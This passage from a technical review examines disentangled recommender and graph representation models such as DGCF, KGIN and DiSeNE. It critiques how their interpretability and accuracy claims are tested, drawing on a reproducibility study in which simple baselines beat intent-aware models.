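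$$S_k(u,i) \leftarrow S_k(u,i) + \mathbf{u}_k^\top \tanh(\mathbf{i}_k)$$

where tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The model repeats these steps once more, and the final weights serve as its estimate of why the user chose the item.

One loss term trains the model to rank items a user chose above items the user didn't choose. A second penalises distance correlation between channels. Unlike IPGDN's penalty, it compares the channels across all users and items, so it measures dependence in the population.

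The model receives only a record of who chose what, without prices, locations or descriptions, so a channel can group restaurants only by their shared visitors. If students eat at cheap places near the university, price and location attract the same people to the same restaurants, and the model has little basis for separating the two intents.

To find out what the channels represent, Wang and colleagues picked two random users of Yelp, a review site. They matched each of the users' visits with its most heavily weighted intent, read the reviews, and named the four intents interest matching, service, price and promotion, and passing the time. They took this as verifying their assumption that several intents drive behaviour.

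The reviews are a sensible source because people often write why they liked a place. But two users are a very small sample, and the people who named the intents knew what they hoped to find. Two of the four names had already appeared as examples in the paper's introduction. For interest matching, one user's review was about the late 1990s and the other's was about a hospital gown, and "special interests" is broad enough to cover almost anything. The weights are also close to even. The edge to the hospital-gown review had a weight of 0.313 for its intent, slightly above its starting value of 0.25.

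A fairer test would have independent readers sort many reviews by motive without seeing the model's assignments, then compare their groupings with the model's. Showing readers shuffled assignments would reveal how often they find a common theme by chance. Wang and colleagues list psychological experiments to "establish the ground truth on user intents" as future work.

Wang and colleagues also tested the channels by weakening them. For each user or item, they divided the weight of the least important intent by a number between 1 and 10 billion. Recommendations stayed about as good up to a factor of 1,000 and got much worse above 10,000. They took the first result as a sign that the intents are independent, and the second as a sign that no intent can be inferred from the others. The pattern is odd, because a weight that is a thousand times smaller should already have almost no effect. One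 possible reason is that the model rescales the weights before it passes messages, which may undo much of the reduction. Worse recommendations after the loss of a channel show that the model uses it, but don't show that it represents a motive.

The dependence scores are similarly hard to interpret. On Amazon-Book, the average distance correlation was 0.104 for DGCF with one layer and 0.117 for NGCF, a GNN recommender without intents. The gap was larger on Gowalla, a network of visited places (0.139 against 0.215), but only DGCF had a loss term that lowers this score. Removing the term hardly affected recommendations. On Yelp, recall (the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20 recommendations) fell from 0.0640 to 0.0637.

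DGCF beat five other recommenders, including DisenGCN, in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. But they also compared it with LightGCN, which they describe as DGCF with a single intent and no independence term, and found the two equally accurate. They say DGCF's advantage over LightGCN is interpretability, and the evidence is the dependence scores and the two users' reviews.

### Simple methods recommend better

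The accuracy gains of such models have since come into doubt. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, searched for recent papers on recommenders that model intents. Thirteen papers in leading outlets met their criteria, and they could run the code of five. Four of these models work on graphs:

- DGCF.
- KGIN, which adds a graph of facts about the items.
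- DCCF, from *Disentangled Contrastive Collaborative Filtering* (2023), which combines message passing with a set of $K$ intents for users and another for items.
- BIGCF, which separates individual from collective intents.

The fifth, IDS4NR, separates a user's own taste from the pull of popular items, and builds on recommenders that don't use message passing.

Shehzad and colleagues kept each paper's data and evaluation code and added six simple methods. They tuned five of these carefully, and the sixth just recommends the most popular items. The table shows recall for the top 20 recommendations, or the top 10 for IDS4NR. The datasets called Gowalla differ between papers, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

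| Model | Dataset | Original paper | Rerun | Best simple method they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF | Gowalla | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.183 |
| DGCF | Amazon-Book | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| KGIN | Alibaba-iFashion | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.122 |
| DCCF | Gowalla | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 |
| BIGCF | Gowalla | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.245 |
| IDS4NR | MovieLens | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.185 |

At least one simple method beat every intent-aware model. The most consistent simple method was RP3β, which scores items using short random walks between users and items and corrects for popularity. It uses the same user-item graph as DGCF but has no channels and learns no representations.

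The DGCF reruns use settings that another research group found. With the settings that Wang and colleagues supplied, recall was only 0.133 on Gowalla and 0.011 on Amazon-Book. For KGIN, Shehzad and colleagues found that 17,290 of the 23,566 users in one of the original datasets had the same interactions in the training and test data. After they fixed this, recall was 0.163 for KGIN and 0.253 for RP3β.

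Shehzad and colleagues attribute the original papers' apparent progress largely to weak comparisons. For example, several papers gave all the competing models the same small number of dimensions instead of tuning it. The intent-aware models might improve with further tuning, which Shehzad and colleagues didn't do. They also caution that five papers can't settle whether graph-based recommenders in general are worthwhile, and cite another study in which some complex models beat well-tuned simple ones.

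The study measured only recommendations, so its results do not show that the channels fail to match real intents. IDS4NR, for instance, had lower recall than the best simple methods but often recommended a wider range of items. A model could identify motives correctly and still recommend worse than a random walk. The results do, however, rule out the indirect argument that DGCF must have found something real about its users because it predicts their choices better than models without intents.

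### Item tags as stand-ins for true factors

Dervishaj and colleagues measured disentanglement directly in five recommender models that learn representations, none of which is a GNN. β-VAE and MacridVAE are designed to disentangle. The other three are PureSVD, a simple matrix factorisation, and the autoencoders MultiDAE and MultiVAE. The data covered CDs, films, local businesses and children's books. As stand-ins for the true factors, they used the tag clusters described earlier, or the names of readers' bookshelves for the children's books.

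Dervishaj and colleagues first tried to reproduce the scores in an earlier paper. For β-VAE on the film data, they obtained a DCI disentanglement score of 0.188, compared with the reported 0.745. On children's books, they obtained 0.105, compared with 0.484. They tried other classifiers and asked for the original code, without success.

The original score may still be right, because the two teams grouped the tags separately, counted different ratings as positive, and chose the representation size differently. But if such choices can move a score from 0.745 to 0.188, a single published value is weak evidence of how well a model's latent factors match real ones.

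In the results for the CD data, the models' design is a poor predictor of their scores. NDCG is higher when a recommender places the right items near the top of its list.

| Model | Designed to disentangle | NDCG for the top 10 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureSVD | No | 0.029 | 0.264 |
| MultiDAE | No | 0.081 | 0.226 |
| MultiVAE | No | 0.085 | 0.214 |
| β-VAE | Yes | 0.057 | 0.130 |
| MacridVAE | Yes | 0.162 | 0.202 |

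MacridVAE made by far the best recommendations, but PureSVD, which made the worst, had the highest disentanglement score. A model without any disentangling term also had the highest score on the film and business data. Across all the models and datasets, Dervishaj and colleagues found no consistent link between disentanglement and accuracy. Correlations that were significant under one grouping of the results disappeared under another. This is evidence against both the claim that disentangling improves recommendations and the common worry that it makes them worse.

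They did find a strong positive link between disentanglement and interpretability, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.95. But no person judged any representation, so this result doesn't show that people find disentangled models easier to understand. The researchers calculated interpretability from the classifiers used for the DCI scores, which predict a user's tag clusters. They applied LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. The interpretability score is high if different classifiers rely on different latent variables.

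The two scores are therefore close relatives. Take two latent variables and two factors, and suppose that the first classifier puts 90% of the importance on the first variable and the second puts 90% on the second. The disentanglement score is 0.53, as in the earlier table of DCI examples. The interpretability score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two lists of shares with their average, (0.5, 0.5). If LIME or SHAP assigns the same shares, the divergence in bits is

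$$H(0.5, 0.5) - H(0.9, 0.1) \approx 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The two scores are identical in this example. With more factors and uneven importances they can differ, but a strong correlation between them is what one would expect from their definitions. To test whether disentanglement helps people, researchers could ask them to predict from the labelled channels what the model will recommend.

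### A subgraph for every dimension

With the models discussed so far, the analyst has to work out what each channel means. *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) introduces DiSeNE, a model with a built-in explanation, in which each number in a node's representation is tied to a part of the graph.

DiSeNE learns without labels. It takes short random walks through the network and trains the nodes that occur together on a walk to have similar representations. The predicted probability of an edge depends on the sum of the products $h_d(u)\,h_d(v)$ over all dimensions $d$, so one can calculate exactly how much each dimension contributes. The importance of dimension $d$ for an edge is its contribution minus the average over all edges $E$:

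$$\phi_d(u,v) = h_d(u)\,h_d(v) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u',v') \in E} h_d(u')\,h_d(v')$$

The edges with positive importance form the subgraph that explains dimension $d$. For example, suppose Anna has a value of 0.9 in dimension $d$, her colleague Ben has 0.8, her cousin Femi has 0.1, and the average contribution is 0.2. Anna's edge to Ben belongs to the subgraph because its importance is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. Her edge to Femi is left out because its importance is negative, at 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.11.

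A second loss term pushes the dimensions to support different groups of nodes. A third prevents empty dimensions, since an empty dimension would trivially differ from all the others.

Piaggesi and colleagues propose five measures:

- Comprehensibility compares each dimension's subgraph with known groups of edges and takes the F1 score for the best match.
- Sparsity is high if a dimension concentrates on few edges.
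- Overlap consistency checks whether dimensions with overlapping subgraphs are also more correlated.
- Positional coherence checks whether nodes have higher values in a dimension if they are closer to its subgraph, compared with the subgraphs of other dimensions.
- Plausibility checks whether a classifier that uses the representation relies on dimensions that match the right group.

Of the five measures, only comprehensibility compares the model with something outside it on the real networks. The next three compare the representation with subgraphs derived from it, and Piaggesi and colleagues measured plausibility only on synthetic graphs, where DiSeNE scored up to 0.97. The table shows comprehensibility for representations with 128 dimensions. DeepWalk is an older method based on random walks, and DINE makes already trained representations easier to interpret.

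| Method | Cora | Wiki | Facebook | Protein interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.363 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.281 |
| DeepWalk with DINE | 0.511 | 0.496 | 0.813 | 0.569 |
| Graph autoencoder with DINE | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.843 | 0.484 |
| DiSeNE, with message passing | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.515 |

DiSeNE is well ahead on three of the four networks. It also has the best positional coherence on Cora (5.3, against 2.3 for the next best method). At predicting missing links, it is only slightly less accurate than the best method on Cora (0.885 against 0.926) and practically level with the best on Facebook.

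The high comprehensibility on Cora seems to conflict with the aim of one distinct structure per dimension. Cora has only 28 groups in this test, so on average four or five of the 128 dimensions must share a group. A dimension with an F1 score of 0.834 must include at least 71% of its group's edges, even if every edge it includes is correct. Many dimensions must therefore overlap heavily. This overlap doesn't lower the score, because each dimension is matched to its best group separately.

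### Explaining the model or the network

In real networks, the groups treated as known are communities, which are sets of nodes with many links among themselves. Piaggesi and colleagues consider it usually reasonable to use these as ground truth. Communities are a fair standard for judging whether a dimension corresponds to a recognisable part of the graph, but they aren't generative factors.

In a town of family firms, a dozen people might be both relatives and colleagues, forming one dense community with two causes. DiSeNE could assign one dimension to this community and get a perfect score without separating work from family. A single factor can also produce many communities. Employment creates one at each large employer, such as a hospital or a mill, and DiSeNE would need a dimension for each, so those dimensions would represent particular workplaces rather than work as a reason for links.

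Communities also depend on the method used to find them. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (2025) reports that models with similar accuracy favoured different clusters in the same real networks. A high comprehensibility score may therefore mean that two methods group the nodes similarly, even though a third, equally accurate method would group them differently.

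DiSeNE's subgraphs thus explain the representation well. They show an analyst which edges a dimension makes more likely, which follows from the model's own formula. But the formula contains no information about the process that produced an edge, such as why Anna knows Ben, beyond the pattern of links.

The same distinction applies to a newer approach that looks for interpretable features after training. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each item's representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Changing some of these features shifted the gender composition of the recommendations while leaving most of each list the same. This kind of intervention gives better evidence than a case study that a feature does what its label suggests. But because it changes only the recommender, it doesn't show whether the feature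 matches a real factor in users' behavior.

A restaurant site could intervene on the process that generates visits by offering a discount to a random half of its users. The lower price would cause some extra visits. If one of DGCF's channels tracks price, visits by users with the discount should have a higher average weight in that channel than visits by other users.
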